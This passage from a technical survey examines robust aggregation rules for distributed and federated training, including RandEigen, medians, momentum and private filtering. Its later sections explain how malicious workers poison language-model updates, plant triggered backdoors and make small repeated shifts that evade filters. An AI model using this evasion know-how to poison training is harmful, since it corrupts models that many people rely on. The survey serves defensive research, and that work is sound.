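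Suppose a fast aggregation rule accurately estimates the honest mean of these data. Subtracting its estimate from the plain average gives a vector that points towards the outliers. With high probability, the εn vectors most closely aligned with it are the outliers. Any two of these outliers that are perpendicular must come from different groups. Scaling both to length 1 and subtracting one from the other gives a good approximation to the top eigenvector. These steps take time of order nd, not counting the time to run the aggregation rule.

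The reduction is informative only if finding the top eigenvector is slow. Choudhary and colleagues stress that exact methods take on the order of d³ operations, but they also estimate that approximate methods such as power iteration take about n²d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 updates with a million entries each, that is 10¹⁰ operations instead of 10¹⁸. Because n²d is linear in d, longer updates alone do not create a bottleneck. Approximate methods become prohibitively slow when n is also large, and at n = d they take d³ operations, the same as exact methods.

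Even n²d overestimates the time needed for the data in the proof. The covariance matrix that Choudhary and colleagues derive implies that the two largest eigenvalues are εd/2 and (1 − ε)εd/2. Each repetition of power iteration therefore multiplies the size of the unwanted part, relative to the rest, by 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, about 66 repetitions reduce it to a thousandth, and each takes time of order nd. So the reduction links aggregation to a problem that is easy to solve on the data used in the proof.

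The nearly-linear-time algorithms of 2019 also pose a difficulty for the argument. Choudhary and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' method needs solvers that nobody has made efficient for long vectors, and that the analysis of Dong and colleagues' method assumes the number of corrupted directions is known. These objections to particular algorithms do not show that every fast algorithm must have such a flaw.

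### RandEigen

Two of HIDRA's three designers, Kolluri and Saxena, later worked with Lee and Chang on a filter that avoids both blocks and thresholds. The filter, RandEigen, works as follows:

1. Multiply each update by a random Gaussian matrix that shortens it to 100 ln d entries, or about 1,400 for d = 1,000,000.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and top eigenvector of the short vectors by power iteration.
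3. Stop if the top eigenvalue has changed by no more than one part in 100,000 since the previous round.
4. Stop if at most (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain.
5. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its distance from the average along the top eigenvector, divided by the largest such distance. Return to step 2, for at most 2εn rounds.

The server then averages the original updates of the workers that remain. It needs a value for ε but no estimate of the honest variance.

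Step 5 uses distances where the filter described earlier uses their squares, so it removes more honest vectors. Suppose ten of 100 vectors are the outliers made of ones. Along the diagonal, the outliers lie 900 from the average and the honest vectors about 100. RandEigen's rule removes all ten outliers and, on average, ten of the 90 honest vectors. With squared distances, it would remove only about one honest vector on average.

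Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen on image classifiers with about 260,000 parameters, trained by 100 workers, and on the language model BERT, with about 134 million parameters and 20 workers. BERT classified sentences by sentiment. In the attacks below, a fifth of the workers were malicious. The times are for the image models.

| Aggregation rule | Seconds per round | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, HIDRA | Fashion-MNIST, HIDRA | BERT, HIDRA |
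|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandEigen | 2.1–2.8 | 94.5% | 93.4% | 76.8% | 92.7% |
| Filter in blocks | 32–42 | 93.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 43.7% |
| Regret minimisation in blocks | 33–40 | 93.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 47.1% |
| Average | under 0.01 | 94.5% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 44.8% |

Under HIDRA, the block filters remove none of the outliers, so they do about as badly as the plain average. RandEigen loses about one percentage point on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST. Lee and colleagues report similar results when up to a third of the workers are malicious, beyond which the defence fails. Against most of the other attacks they tried, the block filters and RandEigen performed about equally well.

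The speed comparison is less certain for BERT. Several of the block filters' times in the BERT table match those in the MNIST table to a hundredth of a second, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters, so this looks like a copying error. For the image models, cutting the time from 35 seconds to 2 is a large improvement, but computing the Gram matrix of 100 of their updates takes only 2.6 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in about a millisecond.

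RandEigen drops both the blocks and the fixed threshold, so the accuracy results do not show the effect of each change separately. HIDRA was also built to beat fixed thresholds, which RandEigen does not use. Lee and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows everything about RandEigen except its random choices, but they did not test an attack designed against it.

### What RandEigen's theorem guarantees

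The main theorem covers a version of RandEigen without the projection, for ε up to 1/12. It limits the expected bias to

√20 · (2/ε + 2)

times the square root of the honest sample's top eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues call this near-optimal because it does not contain d. But the factor is 116 at ε = 1/12 and *grows* as the outliers become rarer, while the usual guarantee for a filter, of order √ε, shrinks.

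The table compares the theorem with the coordinate-wise median for Gaussian honest vectors and unlimited data. The last column gives the vector length at which the theorem's limit falls below the median's worst-case bias.

| ε | Factor in the theorem | √ε | Entries needed to beat the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116 | 0.29 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 188 | 0.22 | 8 million |
| 0.01 | 903 | 0.10 | 5 billion |

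With only 100 updates, the theorem never guarantees a smaller error than the median's. For d = 1,000,000, the square root of the honest top eigenvalue is about 101, so the theorem's limit on the error at ε = 1/12 is about 11,700. The median's bias is 114, and even a single honest vector lies 1,000 from the mean. Longer vectors do not help, because the theorem's limit and the median's then both grow with √d.

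The weakness comes from the proof, which guarantees progress in a round only while the average is off by more than about 2δ/ε, where δ is √20 times the square root of the top eigenvalue. The good experimental results suggest that the filter does much better than this, but without a tighter bound, it could do worse against attacks that nobody has tried.

A separate problem is that, with 100 vectors and ε = 0.2, RandEigen as written may go on removing honest vectors long after the last outlier is gone. The proof that the top eigenvalue falls until the outliers are gone neglects a term of order 1/n because it is supposed to be within the tolerance of step 3. With 100 vectors, this term is about 1%, which is a thousand times the tolerance. Removing one honest vector from a sample that small typically changes the top eigenvalue by about as much, so step 3 will rarely stop the filter. Step 4 can't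 stop it either, because (1 − 5ε)n is zero when ε = 0.2. If the workers' data are alike, the extra removals would be hard to detect from the model's accuracy, since the average of a few honest updates trains a model nearly as well as the average of 80.

Later experiments give some idea of the loss. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) had 30 workers fine-tune Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Some workers trained on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a language model adds to its output. The server used RandEigen to filter out these workers' updates and removed 90% to 97% of them, but about half of all the updates it removed came from workers with clean data. The models' loss on held-out text rose by at most 0.34%.

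When the clean workers also trained on machine-written text and the watermark left no bias, the filter still removed about 40% of the watermarking workers, and 93% of all the workers it removed were clean. These figures are consistent with removing workers at random from a pool of 30, two of them watermarking, until step 4 stops the filter at 20 or fewer. Losing 40% of the updates at random raises the sampling error by about 29%.

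### Whether the projection is large enough

RandEigen's projection to 100 ln d dimensions is designed to preserve distances between pairs of vectors. Under the previous section's bound, preserving the variances that a filter needs takes about 8,000 dimensions for 100 updates, rather than 1,400.

A direct calculation is more favourable. For honest vectors with equal variance in every direction, projecting 100 updates to 1,400 dimensions multiplies the top eigenvalue by about 1.6. Outliers then need a shift about 1.3 times as large to stand out, which is a modest increase. RandEigen has no threshold that this inflation could invalidate.

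With many updates, the same projection is much too small. It compresses the honest vectors' total variance of 1,000,000 into 1,400 directions, so each has a variance of about 720 instead of 1. Outliers can then shift the average by about 8.5 without adding more variance than the honest vectors already have in a projected direction. This is close to the limit of 10 for blocks of 1,000 entries. Because 100 ln d rises slowly, the possible shift also grows almost in proportion to √d, which is the growth RandEigen was meant to prevent. The problem disappears if the effective rank is well below 1,400, because each direction's share of the total variance is then small compared with the top eigenvalue.

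Lee and colleagues justify the projection mainly by averages over all random matrices. On average, projecting an eigenvector and then reversing the projection returns the original. This holds for any number of dimensions, even one, so it cannot show that 1,400 are enough. They also prove that the probability of removing a vector changes by at most 0.11, except with a probability of 8/d^0.225, which is up to 36% for a million entries.

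For 100 updates of a million entries, the projection also takes about 14 times as many multiplications as the Gram matrix.

### The claim to be first

Lee and colleagues present RandEigen as the first aggregation rule with a near-optimal bias and a running time proportional to nd, up to logarithms. This is wrong as a theoretical claim, because the algorithms of Cheng and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues already had such a running time for any fixed ε, with much stronger guarantees on the bias. Lee and colleagues cite neither, although Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena had discussed both in the HIDRA paper.

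RandEigen's running time also depends on n being moderate. It may need 2εn rounds, and each round reads all the remaining short vectors, so the rounds add time of order εn², up to logarithmic factors. This exceeds nd once εn is larger than d. RandEigen does add evidence from training neural networks, with vectors far longer than the 8,192-entry vectors in Dong and colleagues' synthetic tests.

### Layers as blocks

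Huang and colleagues still split updates when they used RandEigen. They filtered each layer of their models separately, and had to divide large layers into 8 or 16 parts to fit them on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. These included the smallest model's embedding layer, which has about 26 million entries.

The projection matrix is the likely reason. For a layer with 26 million entries, it has 44 billion numbers, or about 176 GB at four bytes each, while the 30 updates to that layer take up only 3 GB. With so few updates, the Gram matrix has only 900 numbers, so it would be simpler to leave the projection out.

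Filtering by layer does much less harm than filtering in blocks of 1,000 entries. Suppose the running example has 100 updates and ten layers of 100,000 entries, and the server filters each layer without a projection. The formula for blocks then gives a tolerated bias of 32.6, compared with 31.9 for the whole vector.

Filtering each layer separately works better against an attacker who changes only one layer. A filter on the whole vector would allow a shift of about 32 in that layer, because noise from the other nine layers helps to hide it. A filter on that layer alone would limit the shift to about 10. Since the layers' Gram matrices add up to the Gram matrix of the whole update, a server can run both checks and read the updates only once to compute the Gram matrices.

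## Filtering the updates of models with billions of parameters

So far, honest updates have differed only because each worker draws its own random examples. In federated learning, hospitals, companies or phone owners train a model together without sharing their data, and each holds a different kind of data. Their updates would differ even if each used all of its examples, and an attacker can hide in these differences as well as in sampling noise.

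### The error that differing data forces on any rule

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) measures an aggregation rule by a robustness coefficient κ. Suppose f of the n workers are malicious. A rule has coefficient κ if, whichever n − f workers are honest, the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest updates from that average.

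A small example gives a lower bound on κ. In a group of 100 workers, 90 send 0 and ten send 1, and ten of the 100 are malicious. If the malicious workers are the ten who sent 1, the honest updates are identical, so the rule must return 0. But the malicious workers could also be ten of those who sent 0. The honest average is then 1/9, and the mean squared distance from it is 8/81. The rule still returns 0, with a squared error of 1/81, so κ is at least 1/8. With f malicious workers among n, the same argument gives the lower bound f/(n − 2f), which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites. If honest updates typically lie a distance G from their average, ten attackers among 100 workers can therefore force an error of √(1/8), or 0.35, times G. This is the same limit as the earlier one for bounded covariance, except that larger batches no longer reduce it.

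No training procedure built on top of the rule can avoid the problem. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems that have different best parameters. In every round, a robust rule returns the same vectors for both problems, so any method that uses the rule ends at the same parameters in both and is wrong in at least one.

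In the example, all the differences lie along one line. When they spread over many directions, a filter can do better because its error depends on the largest variance in any direction rather than the total variance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* describes the Covariance-Agnostic Filter, whose coefficient is of order f/(n − 2f) even when measured against the top eigenvalue. According to the paper, this can reduce the error by a factor of up to √d. With few workers, the improvement is much smaller. The total variance of 90 honest updates is at most 89 times their top eigenvalue, so the guarantee improves by a factor of at most √89, or about 9.4, for any d. If the workers fall into two groups, such as speakers of two languages, most of the variance may lie along a single line, in which case the guarantee hardly improves.

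The ε√n rule is also weaker when workers have different data. It compares the median's bias with the sampling error, but if the model is meant to serve exactly these workers, their average is the target and the differences between them cause no sampling error. Only the biases remain, and their ratio is about √(εn), as it is over many rounds of training.

### From a bias in each round to a floor on the gradient

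Let g be the true gradient in some round, e the error of the aggregation rule and γ the step size. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and γ is at most 1/L, one step changes the loss by at most

−(γ/2)‖g‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖².

The first term lowers the bound on the loss, and the second raises it. Summing over T rounds shows that the average of ‖g‖² is at most 2Δ/(γT) plus the average of ‖e‖², where Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink only the first part of this bound, so if every round has a bias of b, the bound guarantees only that the gradient's typical length falls to about b.

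An attacker can reach this floor. Once the gradient is shorter than the bias the rule allows, the attacker may be able to cancel it by choosing e = −g, which stops the parameters from moving. In the running example with 100 updates, training could stall at a gradient of length 32 with a filter and 140 with a coordinate-wise median.

Smaller steps do not reduce the attackers' contribution to the error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves a bound in which the term for ordinary sampling noise is proportional to the step size γ, so it shrinks with the steps. The attackers' term is of order κ(σ² + G²), where σ² is the total noise variance of one update, and does not depend on γ.

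The paper also covers workers whose differences grow with the gradient, with a mean squared distance of at most G² + c‖g‖². The floor from differing data is then of order κG²/(1 − κc). With κ = 1/8, the floor is twice as high at c = 4 as at c = 0, and the guarantee fails once c reaches 8. The floor disappears if G is zero, which happens when one set of parameters suits every worker's data, however different the data are. This is plausible for a very large model fine-tuned on a small dataset, but less so for a model trained on most of its text only once.

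### Larger batches and momentum

Workers can shrink the noise in which outliers hide. A batch k times as large divides both the noise and the bias it permits by √k, but it takes k times as much computation. Momentum has a similar effect at almost no cost. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ,

and sends that instead of the latest gradient. If the noise in different rounds is independent, its variance falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β). This is 19 for β = 0.9, which makes the noise 4.4 times smaller, and 199 for β = 0.99, which makes it 14 times smaller.

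In the running example, momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the filter's bias from 32 to about 7 and the median's from 140 to about 32. Adding momentum to a median therefore reduces the worst-case bias about as much as replacing the median with a filter, and an operator can do both. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves that the σ² part of the floor is unavoidable without momentum and that momentum removes it. The running average includes gradients from earlier parameters, so the steps must be small enough for those gradients to remain relevant.

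Momentum does not reduce the κG² part. Suppose each honest worker's expected update is at distance 200 from the honest average, while the noise has length 1,000. Without momentum, the differences between workers hardly matter. With β = 0.99, the noise falls to 71 and the differences dominate, so more momentum would help little.

### An early warning and the filters that followed

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault warned in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that distance-based rules leave attackers a margin that grows at least as fast as √d. In the running example, two honest updates lie about 1,400 apart because they disagree slightly on each of a million entries. An attacker can send the honest average with 1,000 added to a single entry, which is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another. Krum could select this vector, leaving that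 entry off by a thousand standard deviations.

As a remedy, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan. With n workers, f of them attackers, it selects n − 2f updates and, for each entry, averages the n − 4f values closest to the median. It needs at least 4f + 3 workers, so 100 workers can tolerate 24 attackers. They prove that Bulyan limits an attacker's leeway in each entry to order 1/√d, treating the total noise of an update as fixed. Errors of that size in all d entries still add up to the order of the total noise. Like the median, Bulyan is therefore vulnerable to a small shift in every entry, though it stops a large change to a single one.

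Spectral filters address the small shifts that attackers make to updates. In 2018, Su and Xu analysed one for distributed gradient descent and obtained an error of order √(ε/s) + √(d/(ns)) for workers with s examples each. The first term, which comes from the attackers, has no factor of √d. Data and Diggavi extended the analysis in 2021 to workers who hold different data and take several training steps between rounds. In the same year, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed DnC, a filter meant for neural networks. It picks a random subset of the entries, scores the updates along the top eigenvector for that subset and marks a fixed number with the highest scores. It repeats this several times with new subsets, then averages the updates that it never marked.

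Zhu and colleagues followed in 2022 with the filter that works in blocks of 1,000 entries. Lee and colleagues also tested it on image classifiers against an attack designed for the trimmed mean. Under this attack, plain averaging reached 14.7% accuracy on MNIST and 12.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The block filter reached 94.1% and 78.0%, about the same as RandEigen.

### Honest minorities that look like outliers

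These filters assume that the honest updates form the main cluster and that their average lies near its centre. But in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the CIFAR-10 images unevenly among 100 workers and found that many honest updates formed a dense group away from the honest average, while the rest were scattered. An attacker who sends updates close to the dense group looks honest and makes the honest workers whose updates are scattered look malicious.

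The table shows the accuracy of the models they trained on CIFAR-10 under six earlier attacks and under one that exploits this skew. Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen by Krum's criterion.

| Aggregation rule | Six earlier attacks | Attack on skewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6–59.4% | 42.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2–57.3% | 48.3% |
| Geometric median | 53.6–60.2% | 52.9% |
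| DnC | 60.8–62.5% | 59.2% |

DnC beat the coordinate-wise median by 5 to 12 percentage points under every attack. This is the most direct evidence that a spectral filter helps when workers' data differ, but it is not reliable for all datasets. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the new attack improved on the best earlier attack against DnC by 57.84% when 20% of the workers were malicious.

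A filter can increase the error by removing honest updates. Suppose 70 of 90 honest workers send the same update and the other 20 all send another, at distance D from the first. The honest average is 0.22D from the larger group's update. If ten attackers copy the larger group, the plain average moves by only 0.02D. A filter that removes the ten highest-scoring updates removes ten honest ones from the smaller group, and its error is 0.11D. The coordinate-wise median equals the larger group's update, so its error is 0.22D.

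A filter with the right threshold would remove no updates here, because the attackers lower the variance along the line between the groups from 0.17D², its value for the honest updates alone, to 0.16D². The mistake comes from removing a fixed number of updates regardless of the variance. RandEigen has a similar flaw, because it always performs at least one round of removal, as Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) point out in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*.

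Removing workers can also leave some kinds of data underrepresented. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* learns a weight for each worker instead of treating all the remaining workers equally. Its algorithm searches for weights that would make the next step reduce the workers' weighted loss the most, while capping each weight and limiting how many can be above zero. It worked with 40% malicious workers among 200 on MNIST, but each round requires two exchanges with the workers, and attackers can misreport their losses as well as their gradients. The tests covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

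### The largest models tested

The table lists the largest tests of spectral filters on language models for which the number of parameters is known.

| Model | Parameters | Workers | Malicious or filtered-out group | What the server filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with RandEigen | 134 million | 20 | up to 20% | whole updates |
| GPT-2 Medium, with Spectral Sentinel | 345 million | 64 | 35% | layers |
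| Pythia, with RandEigen | 70–410 million | 30 | 6.6–30% | layers or parts of layers |

The BERT experiment by Lee and colleagues is the largest credible test on whole updates. It ran for only 20 training steps and did not include a coordinate-wise median. With four attackers among 20 workers, ε√n is 0.9, so in a single round even a perfect filter could not have done much better than a median.

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) compares the eigenvalues of the updates with those expected from pure noise. The abstract mentions models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest model in the experiments is GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million. Under attack, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 24.3 with this filter and at least 52.8 with the other defences, compared with 21.1 without an attack. The results deserve caution. In a separate comparison on an image classifier, four defences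 have exactly the same average accuracy of 63.4%, and four others share 58.4%. Mishra also reports that a whole-model version detected slightly more attackers and needed 28 GB for the full covariance matrix. That matrix would take up nearly 500,000 terabytes for GPT-2 Medium, so it is unclear what that version computed.

Huang and colleagues gave every worker in their Pythia experiments data from the same distribution before some workers added watermarks, so the experiments do not test a filter on workers whose original data come from different distributions. The same group's 2026 paper extends the experiments to Qwen and LLaMA models.

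A search of work up to early December 2026 found no test of a spectral filter on whole updates with a billion or more parameters. According to the 2026 watermarking paper, computing the largest variance over all the parameters of a language model takes too much computation to be practical. That is true when using the covariance matrix, but computing it from the Gram matrix of 100 such updates takes seconds. Training 100 copies of the model to produce the updates takes more computation.

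Larger training runs with open participation have instead scored each participant's contribution and paid in proportion to its usefulness. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that does this, and its use in training a model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) combined Gauntlet with heavily compressed updates to train a model with 72 billion parameters. These runs show that open training is possible at this scale, but they are not controlled tests of robust averaging.

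*SENTINEL* (2026) checks workers that each hold only some of a model's layers and pass intermediate results, called activations, to one another. In tests on a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. When they sent random gradients, it identified all of them after one iteration on average. Malicious workers can also corrupt the activations, and no rule for averaging gradients would prevent that.

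### Sending only low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning often freezes the original model and trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. This addition, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, is a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. The same reduction throughout a model with a billion parameters would shorten its updates to about 8 million entries and cut the storage for 100 of them from 200 GB to 1.6 GB. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses such adapters in a system designed to withstand malicious participants.

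Shorter updates reduce the computation a filter needs, but they don't make it more useful relative to a median, because the ε√n rule does not depend on d. They also bring larger models within the range of sizes already tested, since an update with 8 million entries is far shorter than those in the BERT experiment.

Averaging the two factors separately can give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose one worker sends the factors 2 and 0 and another sends 0 and 2. Both products are 0, but the averaged factors are 1 and 1, whose product is 1. *RBLA+* (2026) lists several remedies. The simplest is to give all workers the same fixed factor A and let them train only factor B, which makes the average of the products equal to the product of the averages. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) treats the common practice of aggregating the factors separately as a security weakness,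 since two factors that each look harmless can have a harmful product.

If the workers train both factors, the server can still filter the full products without computing them. The inner product of BᵢAᵢ and BⱼAⱼ equals the trace of (BᵢᵀBⱼ)(AⱼAᵢᵀ), and both matrices in brackets are only 16 × 16. The server can use this identity to compute the Gram matrix exactly. Averaging the surviving products is harder, because the average of 90 adapters of rank 16 can have a rank of up to 1,440. The server has to either add the average to the frozen weights or compress it to a lower rank.

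### Using a small trusted dataset

A server with some trusted examples can compute gradients without relying on the workers. These examples are usually too few to train the model, but they can help estimate the gradient in directions where the workers' updates are suspicious. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify the subspace in which the updates vary most. They estimate the gradient inside it from the trusted data and outside it from the workers' updates. The method allows any number of attackers, and they prove that the error no longer grows with √d.

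The division works because estimating the mean along a few directions takes few examples. If gradients have unit variance in every direction, 100 trusted examples give an estimate along ten directions with an error of about √(10/100), or 0.32. Using them for all one million directions would give an error of 100. The method suits problems with a large corrupted dataset and a small clean one. With only 100 updates, noise in the honest updates alone produces large variances in roughly a hundred directions, so the suspicious subspace is hard to identify.

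The trusted data also have to resemble the workers' data. A server that holds only English text would incorrectly evaluate the updates of workers who train on Swahili.

### Filtering updates that the server cannot read

Updates can reveal private training data, so many federated systems hide them from the server. In secure aggregation, each worker adds random numbers to its update. These cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total and cannot filter individual updates.

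One solution uses two servers that do not collude. Each worker splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the update, and sends one part to each server. The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Comparing updates requires multiplication, so it is slow when the updates are long. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, calculate that an earlier private filter needed about four hours (14,840 seconds) for one round with 32 workers and a ResNet-18 image classifier.

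Zhang and colleagues' system first shortens the updates by random projection. Both servers know the projection matrix, so each can apply it to its own part of the updates without communicating, and only the shortened vectors need private multiplication. This lowers the number of private multiplications from order n²d to order n² log n. They report that four distance-based rules, including Multi-Krum, resist attacks nearly as well with the shortened updates as with the full ones.

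They did not test a spectral filter, but the same approach could produce a Gram matrix. Computing the matrix for 100 updates projected to 8,000 dimensions would take about 40 million private multiplications, compared with 5 trillion for full updates with a billion entries. If the servers then decrypted the matrix, they would learn how similar the workers' updates are, which may be sensitive.

Medians are hard to compute privately because they require comparisons, which take more computation than multiplications. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) replaces sorting with counting. For each entry, small committees of participants count how many values lie below a trial number, then move the trial number up or down. Finding a median between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 such counts. The committees also add noise to protect individual participants. The protocol tolerates up to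 a quarter of participants being malicious, and the experiments included up to a million participants.

This is also where a filter would help most in theory, since ε√n is 100 with a million participants and ε = 0.1. At present, an operator of a very large private system can use a median that works at that scale but has no comparable spectral filter available.

### Choosing between a filter and a median

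The main argument for filtering is that it reduces bias that persists over many rounds. This bias keeps the gradient from shrinking below a floor, which a filter lowers by a factor of three or four when 10 of 100 workers are attackers. Filtering has a further advantage when updates are skewed or sparse, because a median can discard the updates for a rare word or from a minority of workers in every round even without an attack, whereas a filter with a sound threshold returns nearly the plain average when nothing is wrong. Filtering also requires few additional resources if the server already stores all the updates. DnC's lead on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this argument.

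The median's disadvantage is limited when there are few updates. With 100 updates and roughly symmetric noise, its total error in one round is less than twice the filter's, and momentum lowers its bias by as much as switching to a filter would. The median also needs no threshold or estimate of ε, and it cannot discard nearly all the honest updates, as badly tuned filters have done. Filters are harder to tune when workers have different data, because the variance of the honest updates then depends on which workers take part in each round.

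Medians also improve if the server first replaces each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, which draws the honest updates closer together. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves that this step changes a rule's coefficient from κ to (8κ + 4)αC, where both coefficients are defined with plain instead of squared distances. Here C is a constant that depends on the updates, and α is at most f/(n − f), which is 1/9 for ten attackers among 100 workers. The benefit is greatest when attackers are rare. The guarantee still depends on how far honest updates lie from their average, not on the variance in a single direction.

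For language models, the median's suppression of updates for rare words seems the more serious problem, since it occurs even when every worker is honest. That favours a filter, provided the operator has tested the filter's threshold on trusted workers with similarly varied data. Without such a test, or with only a handful of possible attackers among a thousand workers, a median with momentum is a reasonable choice if the updates are not too sparse or skewed. No direct comparison on a model with billions of parameters supports either choice.

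### Harm that a small bias does not prevent

A backdoor makes a model behave normally except when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Filters can stop crude backdoor attacks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, where a fifth of the workers were malicious, a backdoor in BERT worked on every test input when the server used plain averaging, on 9.1% with a block filter, and on 6.6% with RandEigen. However, the malicious workers sent updates that stood out from the rest, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that adds little bias at each step might still succeed.

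A small shift repeated every round can eventually exceed the sampling error. With 100 updates of unit variance, the sampling error along any one direction is 0.1, ten times larger than a shift of 0.01. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 1, and the random errors typically add up to 0.1 × √100, which is also 1. After that, the accumulated shift is typically larger. A better estimator would not solve this, because the smallest achievable bias at ε = 0.1 is at least 0.14 in every round, even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that small, consistent deviations can pass RandEigen and leave a detectable watermark in the finished model.

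Convergence guarantees don't rule out backdoors either. *SENTINEL* includes a proof that undetected attacks can move the parameters only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, which protects the model's ordinary accuracy. But a model with a backdoor can also lie in that neighbourhood and have excellent ordinary accuracy. Finding a backdoor requires separate tests of how the finished model behaves, and preventing one requires some control over who contributes and what data they use.
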